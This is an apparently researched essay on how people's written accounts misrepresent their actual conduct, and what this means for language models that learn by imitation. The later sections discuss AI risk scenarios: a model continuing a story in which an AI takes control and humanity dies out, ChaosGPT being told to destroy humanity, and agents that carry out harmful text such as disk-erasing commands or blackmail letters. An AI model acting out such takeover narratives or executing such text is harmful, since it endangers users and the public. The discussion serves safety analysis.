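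Even so, the profiles were a good guide to the people. Together with gender, the height, weight and age people reported accounted for 95% or 96% of the variation in the true figures. Gender explains some of this, because it already helps a lot in predicting height. The most deceptive daters may also have declined to visit a laboratory. Still, few participants strayed far from the truth, although they had a strong wish to impress and could write at leisure. Toma and colleagues suggest that the prospect of meeting restrained them. A date would notice if someone had added four inches to their height, but might not notice half an inch.

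People's reports of their screen time match the record only loosely. Parry and colleagues pooled 44 studies that compared people's estimates of their phone, computer or social media use with logs from the devices or networks. The average correlation was .38, no stronger than the link Kraus found between attitudes and later actions.

In the formula above, a correlation of .38 means that people's errors vary about 2.4 times as widely as their real screen time. This is a simplification, because several studies have found that the errors depend on how much people use their devices.

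Averages were also unreliable. In 49 comparisons, the average report was within 5% of the average log only three times, too high 23 times and too low 23 times. Pooling all 49, Parry and colleagues estimated that people overreport by 21%, but the plausible range runs from 6% too little to 54% too much. Questionnaires about "problematic use", which ask, for example, whether people feel unable to put their phones down, correlated with the logs at only .25. Logs can also be wrong, since they may count an app running in the background as use, but such errors are unlikely to explain so weak a correlation.

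Exercise reports seem to fail in both ways. *Interactive Multimodal Ambulatory Monitoring* describes a review of 187 studies that found an average correlation of .37 between reported and measured activity. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −.71 to .98.

When a language model, or anyone else, learns from many accounts, personal errors average out but shared errors remain. A million people who overstate their churchgoing give the same inflated picture as a thousand. The learner can correct for this only with evidence from outside the accounts, such as a count of the people in church.

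### Writing and lying

Writers can polish their accounts because they have time to think and revise, and readers can't see them blush or hesitate. But writing also leaves evidence that readers can go back to. To find out whether people lie more in writing, Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie, in *Deception and Design* (2004), asked students to keep a diary of their social interactions and lies for seven days. The 28 students who followed the instructions recorded 1,198 interactions and 310 lies. They lied in 37% of telephone calls, 27% of face-to-face conversations, 21% of instant-message exchanges and 14% of emails.

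The results contradicted two existing theories. One predicted that people would lie most face to face, because a delicate task calls for a medium with plenty of cues and quick feedback. The other predicted that people would prefer to lie at a distance, especially by email, because lying is uncomfortable. Hancock and colleagues explained the results by three features of each medium: whether people respond to each other at once, whether the exchange leaves a record, and whether they are in different places. Most everyday lies are unplanned. If a friend asks what you think of his new shirt, you have to answer immediately, but few people face that question while writing an email. A telephone caller can also claim to be working while looking at something else, and the call usually leaves no record.

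The students recorded only nine lies by email, too few to establish much, and the method relies on people reporting their own lies honestly. However, a larger diary study gave a similar ranking. In The Conversation's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, the communication researcher David Markowitz describes how 250 people recorded a week of interactions. They lied most often by telephone and video chat and least often by email, but the differences were small. Who was communicating predicted lying better than the medium did.

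Other studies link email with more dishonesty. In three experiments, Naquin, Kurtzberg and Belkin (2010), in *The Finer Points of Lying Online*, found people more willing to lie by email than with pen and paper, and more likely to feel justified. They suspected that people see paper as having more legal weight and email as fleeting, although email is harder to erase, according to DePaul University (2008). *Online communication boosts lying* (2011) reports research by Robert Feldman and Mattityahu Zimbler at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which people meeting for the first time lied most by email.

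These findings are compatible, because most people email colleagues and friends whom they will deal with again, while strangers in an experiment have less to lose. Paper and email are both text, so the difference between them shows that writers respond to how permanent a message feels rather than how permanent it is. On balance, writing probably prevents many of the small lies people tell in conversation. The lies that remain are more deliberate. Hancock's students rated their email lies at 6.3 on a nine-point scale of planning, compared with 3.3 for lies told face to face. Diaries of lies also miss some of what editing does, because someone who leaves the embarrassing half of a story out of an email may never think of it as lying.

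### Privacy brings admissions

People also write things they would not say to someone's face. In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. Across seven studies, people who filled in a form themselves reported illegal drug use 1.3 times as often as people who answered an interviewer, according to *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014).

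Churchgoing follows the same pattern. The journalist Cathy Lynn Grossman reported on a survey in which 15% of Catholics told a telephone interviewer they did not go to church, while 33% said so online. Among adults under 30, the figures were 31% and 49%.

Gnambs and Kaspar combined 460 results from experiments with 125,672 people and found that people admitted to more undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper. The difference was largest for the most sensitive behaviour and when people answered alone. Other studies had found that teenagers reported less drinking and marijuana use with their parents present when they answered on paper but not on a computer, perhaps because an answer on a screen feels less exposed. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (2011), a review by Ivar Krumpal, likewise concludes that researchers can get more accurate answers by making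 people less uncomfortable.

People disclose more in private, but they still leave a good deal out. Blair and colleagues cite a finding that between 30% and 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use. If 20% of adults in a town used drugs and half of those users denied it to an interviewer, the interviews would put drug use at 10%. A private form that raised this by a factor of 1.3 would give 13%, recovering three of the ten missing percentage points.

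Accounts that contain more admissions are not always more accurate. Men exaggerate their number of sexual partners, according to Religion Online's *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, and Gnambs and Kaspar mention people who invent troubles to win sympathy or attention. What counts as flattering depends on the audience. A private form removes one audience, but a teenager who fills it in next to his friends still has them as an audience.

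### Confessions, courts, newspapers and leaks

Some texts describe the conduct that people leave out of surveys. They are harder to test against behaviour records, because often nobody would know about the conduct without them. To judge them, we have to consider how each was produced.

An anonymous confession on a web forum has some of the advantages of a private survey form, because the writer has no reputation to protect. But everyone who takes a survey gets the same question, while people who confess online choose to do so. They write about acts that trouble them or that they are secretly proud of. Other users reward a good story with attention, and nobody can check whether it happened. The cyclist would be unlikely to confess to riding through a red light on an empty road, because she would not expect anyone to care.

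Court records are more reliable about a particular event than people's own accounts. Each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, witnesses can be punished for lying, and the file may contain direct records of behaviour, such as bank statements or camera footage. But a case reaches court only if the act was arguably unlawful, somebody complained and somebody thought they could prove it. Most criminal convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, often negotiated, so a defendant may admit to something less serious than what he did. Some people also confess to crimes they did not commit.

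Reporters can question several people and ask for documents, so a careful article may describe an event better than anyone involved would. But editors choose events that are new, harmful or connected to someone famous. They have no reason to report that an accountant filed an honest return. A reader who learned about accountants only from newspapers could know a lot about particular frauds without knowing how rare fraud is.

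Leaked correspondence has the advantage that its writers did not expect the public to read it. They may still have tried to look good to their bosses and colleagues, but many of the messages are themselves acts, as when a manager writes "delete the test results".

How much messages reveal about ordinary behaviour depends on who selected them. If a leaker picks out the ten worst emails, they may all be genuine and still give a false impression of the office. A complete archive is far better evidence. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American regulators published roughly half a million emails from about 150 of its employees. Most of them concern routine business and personal plans rather than fraud. But the public has this archive only because of a scandal, and Enron was not a typical company.

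### From near to far

An accurate account may describe an unusual event, so these texts cannot all be ranked on a single scale. For each kind of text, the table shows how well it matches the conduct it describes and, separately, what kind of conduct it makes seem more common than it is.

| Kind of text | Match with the conduct it describes | Conduct that it makes look too common |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that carry out an act, such as an order or a threat | Very close, since writing is the act | Acts that people perform in writing |
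| Personal facts that a reader will soon be able to check | Close, with small flattering errors | Little, if everyone has to state them |
| Court records and careful journalism | Fairly close | Harmful, illegal or surprising acts |
| Answers on a private form | Moderate, and weak for amounts and frequencies | Creditable acts, slightly |
| Answers to an interviewer | Weaker where people might feel judged | Creditable acts |
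| Anonymous confessions | Unknown, as nobody can check | Shameful or remarkable acts |
| Public accounts of one's own good conduct | Probably weak | Creditable acts |

The evidence is best for the dating profiles and the two kinds of survey answer. The other rows are inferred mainly from what the writers stand to gain and who can contradict them.

Survey answers are a small part of what people write about themselves. Far more is in messages, posts and profiles, where people choose their own subjects and usually write under a name that others know. A man who posts that he always stops for pedestrians has probably never counted how often he does, and the friends who see his post won't check. He has the same reasons to flatter himself as someone answering an interviewer, and he also has time to edit. People who write about their everyday conduct are usually in the same position, so their accounts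 probably belong near the bottom of the table.

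## Which conduct is never written down?

Most conduct is never written down. The average American spends 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care, 266 on leisure and 247 on work, according to the national time-use diaries used in *XChoice* (2026), a study of how people and language models divide up a day. Hardly anyone writes about routine activities like brushing their teeth, because readers would soon lose interest.

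Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It would exist even if every writer were honest and had a perfect memory.

### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

Programs that learn general facts by reading often rely on the assumption that the more often people write about something, the more often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) checked this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

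The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" raises the count for breathing to only 1.9 million, although a person takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day and hardly anyone commits murder. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Some ordinary acts are mentioned often. "Spoke" and "laughed" both appeared more often than "murdered", perhaps because writers need such words to report conversations.

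The effect is clearer for crashes, because officials count them. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash figures for 2006 with the number of times each kind of crash appeared in the web text. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

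The web text also covers other years, other countries and fiction, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, someone who judged by mentions alone would think planes crash about a third as often as cars. The official figures show 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the mismatch. The first is what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity: people in conversation try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If everyone knows that pencils are usually yellow, only a blue one is worth describing. The second is that people prefer to talk about what interests them, so they can leave out rare things and mention common ones. A scratch on the left arm goes unmentioned even though it may be less common than a pregnancy. Reports of forest fires always give the number of homes destroyed, but seldom the number of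 chipmunks killed.

Hints in what people write can reveal some of what they leave out. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A program that only counts statements will miss these hints, but a language model, which has to predict every word, might pick them up.

### Do language models fill in what people leave out?

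In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) gave the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 openings such as "The person is" and recorded the score each model gave various verbs as the next word. They compared these scores with estimates of how often people do each thing in a lifetime, drawn mostly from American statistics. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies agree and grows as they differ more.

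All three language models were further from real life than plain word counts from the web, which scored 2.94. RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some everyday acts, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events even more than the web text did. When GPT-2 continued a story in which a man turns on a tap, one version had his blood spraying everywhere. BERT's top predictions included "killed", and it overrated dying, possibly because it was trained on Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people.

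A weakness of the test is that "killed" may be a good guess about English prose, and a model that makes it could still answer correctly if asked whether people breathe more often than they murder. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar amplification for the colours of objects, where models followed the biased text more closely than they followed human perception.

Those models are tiny by current standards, and recent studies of larger ones mostly test related questions. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models can tell if one statement follows from another. Models tended to succeed when the right answer matched the frequency pattern in ordinary text and to fail when it didn't. Extra training on this task made them more sensitive to the pattern.

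*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) comes closer to separating the information a model has from what it writes unprompted. The researchers asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models relied on word associations and mentioned feelings and inner states much less than people do. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at more than .37, compared with about .97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. When the models instead rated how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch and so on, the best model reached .76, against a human ceiling of about .89, and larger models did better. The study concerns concepts rather than conduct, but it suggests that a large model can have a good deal of information about ordinary experience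 and still leave it out, much as human writers do.

A simulation of ordinary days had a similar result. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, used language-model agents to play residents of Philadelphia. Without data on how people spend their time, the agents' routines correlated at .53 with real ones, and employed adults spent much of the day eating, sleeping and washing and almost none of it at work. With time-use data in their instructions, the correlation rose to .91. Some of the failure probably came from the simulation software, which drove the first set of agents by needs such as hunger. The second set was also scored against the same data it had been given. In a fairer test, against a heatwave survey that neither set had received, the correlations were .35 for the first set and .84 for the second.

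A camera doesn't skip what is obvious, but many image models learn from pictures paired with captions, and people write the captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the about two billion captions in the LAION collection describe where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". For a family of open models trained on LAION, more data and more parameters did not improve performance on spatial questions and barely improved it on captions containing "not". Commercial models from 2024 did much better on position, mostly scoring above 90%, but still scored between 22% and 65% on "not", where people score 100%. Their developers don't publish the training data, so it is hard to know what made the difference.

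Kamath and colleagues also had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under standard instructions, people mentioned what was absent from the picture in two captions and what came before or after in two. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People could see them but had not thought them worth writing. Expectations also affect newer image models. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), the best commercial model tested got about 60% right on pictures that break common expectations, compared with 96% for people.

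### Temptations resisted

People rarely write about the things they didn't do. Suppose a cashier notices that nobody is watching, thinks about pocketing a £20 note and leaves it in the till. At the end of the day the till balances, just as it would if she had never thought of taking the note. She has no reason to tell anyone, and if she did, her manager might start to doubt her honesty.

Such moments seem to be very common. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults a device that beeped at random times during a week and asked whether they felt a desire. The participants reported 7,827 desires, for things like food, sleep and checking their messages, and tried to resist about two in five. When they tried, they gave in about one time in six. These are still self-reports, although the participants had little time to forget or embellish what happened.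 Almost none of these small struggles would have been recorded without the study.

People also don't write down minor rule-breaking that nobody sees. Roadside counters run by Britain's Department for Transport show that nearly half of cars on free-flowing motorways exceed the 70 mph limit, but the drivers don't write about it. No counter records how many people read a colleague's screen on the way to the printer or tick a box for a check they skipped.

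People also reject options without mentioning them. The minutes of a meeting record the decision and perhaps the main alternative, but not the plan that the treasurer rejected as slightly dishonest before she arrived. Novelists do describe such thoughts, but they invent them and choose temptations that have consequences, so readers of fiction meet far more adulterers and embezzlers than people who briefly considered adultery or embezzlement and decided against it.

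Psychologists have largely left the gap unfilled. Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007), in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, complained that researchers in personality and social psychology had mostly stopped watching people do things. Most studies asked participants to rate, remember or imagine something, usually by ticking a box or pressing a key. Watching real behaviour takes longer, costs more and raises harder ethical questions, as the fake shocks and job interviews described earlier suggest.

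Very different people can leave identical text, which is a problem for an imitation learner. Suppose one clerk is never tempted to read the private file on his desk, another is tempted but doesn't read it, and a third reads it and puts it back. All three then email their manager, "File returned this morning." The email gives the model no example of the second clerk resisting temptation, which is the conduct that anyone hoping imitation will limit how often a model snoops would want it to copy.

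### Skills that people can't describe

The clerk could have described his minute of temptation if anyone had asked him, but people often struggle to describe a physical skill even when asked. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge of this kind is called tacit.

Cycling was one of Polanyi's favourite examples. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side she is falling to, and the curve holds her up. If she tips by an angle θ while riding at speed *v*, the radius of the curve she needs is

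*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a tilt of five degrees, that gives a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half the speed. Cyclists manage this all the time, and scarcely any of them could state the rule. Knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner upright either.

People may even describe their own movements wrongly. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left, and then steers into the turn. Wilbur Wright, who had been a bicycle maker, asked dozens of riders how they turned left, and none of them got it right at first. They thought they simply turned the handlebars to the left, and a model trained on their answers would have learned the same mistake.

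Some bodily knowledge gets into language. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and language models understand words. It found that models could learn much about emotion from text alone, but their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor by comparison. Knowing that silk feels smooth is also very different from knowing how hard to grip a wet glass.

Robots need that second kind of knowledge, so roboticists have tried to work out how much of it is missing. Goldberg (2025) estimated in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. He converted the amount of training data to time at standard rates of reading and viewing. The figure seems reasonable. Reading 240 words a minute,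 day and night, for 100,000 years comes to 12.6 trillion words, and Meta reported training its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words.

For robots, the equivalent data would pair video with the exact commands sent to each motor. The largest collection of this kind that Goldberg knew of held about one year's worth. Human operators produced it by repeatedly steering robots through tasks such as folding towels. He told an interviewer in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440,000 years to produce 100,000 years of data.

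YouTube holds some 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but a flat picture doesn't show a finger's precise position in space. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Computer simulations work well for robots that walk or fly but badly for robots that handle objects, because the tiny forces where a gripper touches a surface are hard to model.

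The 100,000-year figure measures how much data language models have, and nobody knows how much a robot would need. A year of reading and a year of folding towels also contain different amounts of information. Meanwhile, collections of robot data are growing. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in a year, or over 11 years' worth. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth in four years, although all of it came from sorting parcels. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the shortage is large, and a lack of variety may be harder to fix than a lack of hours.

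### The manual and the job

Workplaces produce a great deal of writing about physical tasks, including manuals, checklists and training notes. Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think a job goes, from work as done, which is how people actually do it. The two differ even when everyone works diligently, because procedure writers assume that the equipment works, the supplies have arrived and only one thing needs doing at a time. When those assumptions fail, workers improvise. Trade unions have long known how much depends on this improvisation, because service often slows drastically during a work-to-rule, a form of protest in which staff follow every written instruction exactly.

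Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2010) measured the gap between written procedure and practice in two Sydney hospitals. Observers followed 98 nurses for 505 hours as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine. For 74% of doses, the nurse failed to follow at least one required step, such as reading the label or checking the patient's identity. Interruptions made this more likely, but the rate was still 70% without them. Nurses who knew they were being watched may have been more careful than usual.

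Very little of this appears in the hospital's paperwork. In a later study (2015), Westbrook's group observed 7,451 doses and found at least one error, such as a wrong dose or a wrong rate of infusion, in 2,043 of them. Staff had not filed an incident report for any of these. They may not have noticed many of the errors, and they were reluctant to report themselves for the ones they did notice.

Successful improvisation is even less likely to be written up. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite note in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015) that if a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, investigators study the one failure and nobody studies the other 9,999. A language model trained on hospital documents therefore learns from procedures, which describe how the work should go, and from a few accounts of disasters. Neither describes how staff usually give a patient her tablets on a busy evening.

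### Talk

Nurses tell each other how the job really works, but mostly out loud. In the April 2026 essay *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, published on Schneier on Security, the historian Ada Palmer and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that language models have very little access to unscripted conversation, even though it makes up most language.

A rough calculation shows how much speech is never written down. Mehl and colleagues (2007) fitted 396 university students with recorders that switched on at intervals and estimated that the students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If five billion adults talk roughly that much, they produce about 80 trillion words a day, more than six times what Goldberg's imaginary reader reads in 100,000 years.

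The material that does reach the models is an unrepresentative sample of conduct. Film and television dialogue is scripted, and police dramas make up a quarter of American prime-time programmes, according to Palmer and Schneier. Insults on social media stay online for years, while a phone call in which two people make up leaves no record. Historians face the same problem with much older records. Cicero wrote about a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving uses of the Roman word for republic, so readers may well overestimate how much other Romans thought about the republic.

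Some unscripted speech does get written down. Podcasts, interviews and parliamentary debates all leave transcripts, and *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But these speakers know they have an audience. A podcast guest describing how she runs her team has the same reasons to flatter herself as someone writing about it. When she asks a colleague in a corridor to "just sign it, nobody checks", no one records it.

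### What computers record

Computers keep enormous quantities of records of some conduct. Programmers save each change to their code as a "commit", banks store every payment, game sites keep every move, and servers log who opened which file and when. These records accumulate whether or not anyone finds the acts interesting. A train passenger who taps her card at the barrier leaves the same kind of entry whether she is on time or late.

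Most of these records never become training text. Banks and employers keep theirs private and often delete them after a few years. Developers have also thrown out much of what was public because it makes poor reading. When Google researchers built C4, a widely used collection of web text, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and discarded any page with a curly bracket on it. Those rules remove menus and stray code, and they would also remove most server logs.

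Code is the main exception, since AI developers now seek it out. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) collected four terabytes of commits from public projects. To train a model to follow instructions, they kept only the commits whose messages read like a clear request for the change, which left about two gigabytes, or one part in 2,000. Even these commits show only the finished change and a line about its purpose. They leave out failed attempts, tests the programmer decided not to run, and the deadlines behind those decisions.

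An imitation learner needs that surrounding situation too. Chess records come closest to including it. The site Lichess publishes billions of games, and the position on the board contains almost all the information a player had when choosing a move. A bank statement, by contrast, shows that a man paid £40 to a pharmacy, but not what he needed, what else he could afford that week or what he put back on the shelf. A server log may show that an employee opened a colleague's file at 11:42 p.m., but the entry would look the same whether she was snooping or fixing a fault.

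## Does learning from text limit what a model says or what it does?

A server log can leave out an employee's reasons for opening a file, and a written account can also leave out or misdescribe the act itself. To work out what a language model copies from such accounts, we need to separate how often people do something from how they write about it afterwards.

Let *p*(*a*|*s*) be the chance that a person in situation *s* does act *a* (the bar means "given"). Let *r*(*t*|*s*, *a*) be the chance that text *t* results once they have done it, counting "no text" as one possible *t*. The chance that the situation leads to text *t* is then

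*m*(*t*|*s*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*|*s*) *r*(*t*|*s*, *a*),

where Σₐ means adding up over every act the person might have done. Conduct is *p*. Everything that happens between the act and the page is in *r*, including whether the person remembers, wants to tell anyone and tells the truth.

Training by prediction recovers *m*, because it pushes the network's probabilities towards how often each text occurs. Conduct affects that only as one ingredient of the sum. (Strictly, the network receives the text so far and not the situation, so it learns an average of *m* over all the situations in which people write that text.)

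*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls the same process a camera, meaning any operation that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera includes what people put on the internet, how developers collect and filter it, and how they cut it into tokens. The model learns to predict the camera's output. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people, notes that the training data contain no direct recording of what authors did, though authors describe it at length.

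### A thousand wallets

Suppose 1,000 people each find a wallet in the street. Six hundred return it, and 180 of them write about it. The other 400 keep it. Eight of them admit it in writing, 32 write that they returned it, and the rest write nothing.

That makes 220 accounts, and in 212 of them (96%) the finder returns the wallet. The true rate is 60%.

Lying explains less than half of the difference. Of the people who returned the wallet, 30% wrote an account, compared with 10% of those who kept it, so returners wrote 180 of the 220 accounts. If every keeper who wrote had told the truth, the return rate in the accounts would still have been 82%. The 32 lies raised it to 96%.

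If a language model trained on these accounts imitates them perfectly, it will continue the opening "I found a wallet in the street, and" with a returned wallet 96% of the time. That output is accurate as imitation because it matches how people continue the sentence.

### The same accounts from different people

Even a reader who knows that people flatter themselves can't work backwards from 96% to the true rate using the accounts alone. In a second invented town, 800 of the 1,000 finders return the wallet, and 212 of them write about it truthfully. The other 200 keep it, and eight of them admit it. Of these 220 accounts, 96% describe a return, although the true rate is 80%.

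| | Wrote "returned" | Wrote "kept" | Wrote nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, returned it | 180 | 0 | 420 | 600 |
| First town, kept it | 32 | 8 | 360 | 400 |
| Second town, returned it | 212 | 0 | 588 | 800 |
| Second town, kept it | 0 | 8 | 192 | 200 |

In both towns, 212 people write that they returned a wallet, eight write that they kept one, and 780 write nothing. The first town has twice as many people who keep wallets as the second, and some of them lie about it, but training on either town's accounts would produce the same model.

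Many other towns would fit too. Even if nobody lies, the true rate could be anywhere from 21%, if all the silent people kept the wallet, to 99%, if they all returned it. More accounts would not narrow this range.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, which means different answers fit the data equally well. It also occurs in health and public safety statistics. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) notes that researchers who have only a count of reported cases cannot easily separate the true number of cases from the chance that someone reports a case.

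Researchers get around the problem by adding assumptions or evidence. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) assumes that biased reporting shifts the result by a fixed amount, then compares places that are alike underneath but report differently. For the wallets, that would mean finding two towns whose people are equally honest but differ in how much they boast, and we can't identify such towns from the accounts. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) describes an image-labelling program that separately estimates what is in a picture and what people would mention. It did better than earlier methods, but it had the pictures to work from, and a model that reads about wallets has no comparable evidence.

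### From text to action

A perfect text imitator writes what people write in a given context. Whether that text has any effect in the world depends on what the model's developers have connected it to.

Cohen and Hutter rely on this step when they answer the worry that an imitator good enough to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue goals of its own. Suppose the planner works out which keystrokes would send emails and use a bank account to get some computers manufactured. No computers get made unless the planner actually sends the emails and uses the account, and the argument behind the worry doesn't show that it would do either. This is a good reply for a system that only predicts text, but developers who build an agent deliberately supply the missing step.

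Suppose a program carries out act *x* whenever the model writes any of a certain set of texts. The agent's chance of doing *x* is the sum of the model's probabilities for those texts. If the model imitates well, the imitation bound keeps that sum close to how often people write one of those texts in the same context, regardless of how often they do *x*.

If the wallet model were connected to a robot that does whatever the model's sentence describes, for example, the robot would return 96% of the wallets it finds. It would be much more honest than the people whose accounts the model learned from. That is a good outcome for wallets, but it results from how people write about wallets, and they write differently about other acts.

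### Tighter or looser than conduct

When people write about an act less often than they do it, the limit on how often the model does it is lower than the human rate. In the first town, 40% of finders keep the wallet but under 4% of accounts describe someone keeping it, so the robot keeps wallets about a tenth as often as people do. The same is probably true of much petty misconduct, such as speeding on an empty motorway or ticking the box for a skipped check.

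Learning from text limits a model less when people write about an act more often than they do it. Crime novelists describe thefts they would never commit, a teenager boasts about a fight that didn't happen, and a bank prints a sample of a fraudulent email so that customers will recognise one. Each of these texts makes the model more likely to produce something similar, although the writer didn't intend to steal, fight or defraud anybody.

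Fiction could reverse the result in the wallet example. Suppose 400 short stories about found wallets were added to the 220 accounts, and the finder kept the wallet in 300 of them because returning it immediately would leave little plot. Then 308 of the 620 texts, or 50%, would describe keeping the wallet, compared with 40% of real finders. A good model would use context to distinguish the two kinds of text. After "This happened to me last week" it would have the finder keep the wallet 4% of the time, and after "Chapter One" 75% of the time. Whether the robot is more or less honest than people would then depend on which kind of text its instructions resemble.

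A person can read all 400 stories without becoming a thief. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models lack this separation between reading and acting, because pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior", whereas people copy others only when something makes them want to. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but you become less likely to if someone you despise does. Byrnes thinks this direct copying is largely why current models seem nice, because people who write kindly usually go on being kind. He also warns that training data differ systematically from human behaviour, partly because so much of the data is fiction.

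### Stories whose plans would not work

In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined how fiction might make an imitative model dangerous. In his scenario, the model comes to treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as such stories usually go, with the AI taking control and humanity dying out.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that this is unlikely to happen by accident. The text a model learns from comes from people on Earth, so a good predictor is unlikely to treat it as coming from inside a story unless the opening text plainly begins one. They accept that somebody could arrange this deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous user told in 2023 to destroy humanity. Their main reply, described earlier, is that human authors cannot write plans that would really work.

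This reply does not cover harms that an ordinary author can write out correctly. A novelist who needs a blackmail letter will write one that would frighten a real recipient. A screenwriter can look up the command that erases a disk, and a false invoice in a story about fraud may be good enough to send. In these cases the fictional text is identical to the working text, so an agent's program would carry it out in the same way.

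The reply is also weaker for harms that only experts can cause, because experts write too. Security researchers circulate working attack code, and most publish it so that others can fix the flaw. Here the protection depends on how rarely such text appears in a given context, not on the author's ignorance.

### When writing is the act

Some text is conduct rather than a description of conduct. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this point about speech in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A person who says "I promise to pay you back" is making a promise, not reporting one. Apologies, bets, resignations and orders work the same way, and so do many things people write, such as contracts, computer programs and most work emails.

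For texts like these, *r* is much simpler. Writing the text is the act, so a learner that recovers how often people write threatening emails also recovers how often they threaten people by email. When an agent writes code or answers customers' letters, the limit applies to what it does as well as what it says, and agents do much of their work by writing.

Training data contain only the acts that somebody kept and published. Suppose programmers leave a password in 100 of every 1,000 programs they write, but notice and correct 80 of these mistakes before publishing. The mistake will then appear in 2% of the programs a model learns from, although programmers made it in 10%. This gap is useful if we want the model to write clean code, but it means the data still reflect what people chose to show.

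Austin himself made the other qualification, that words carry out an act only in the right circumstances. "I now pronounce you married" does nothing unless the speaker has the authority to marry people, and an actor who says it on stage marries nobody. Much of the threatening, ordering and promising in a language model's training data comes from novels, plays, textbooks and sample letters, where nobody is actually threatened, ordered or promised anything. Similarly, a website for beginners may print a destructive command under the heading "Never type this" without deleting anything. If a model reproduces the page in a chat, no harm follows, but a program that runs every command in the model's output would wipe the disk.

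Learning from real emails and code can limit what an agent does only to the extent that the model distinguishes text that people sent or ran from text they only displayed. The surrounding words often make the difference clear, so a strong model should usually tell them apart. It would be most likely to fail when an agent's situation looks like an exercise or a story.

### Where the data are silent

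Even if imitation limits only what a model says, that limit might be useful, because people can read the text. *When can a mimic surprise you?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who can forecast a mimic's training data can also forecast the mimic. It starts from a result in probability theory that if two reasoners watch the same sequence of events, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts eventually converge. A person who has read a great many books will then predict the next real book about as well as the model does. Since the model writes by drawing from its own forecasts, her predictions about real books also hold for the books it writes.

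She doesn't need to predict every word. If she knows that a third of fantasy novels are worth reading, she can expect the same of the model's fantasy novels, although she could not write one herself. The same argument applies to the wallets. Someone who has noticed that the finder returns the wallet in nearly all written accounts can predict what the model will write and what the robot will do, without knowing whether people are honest.

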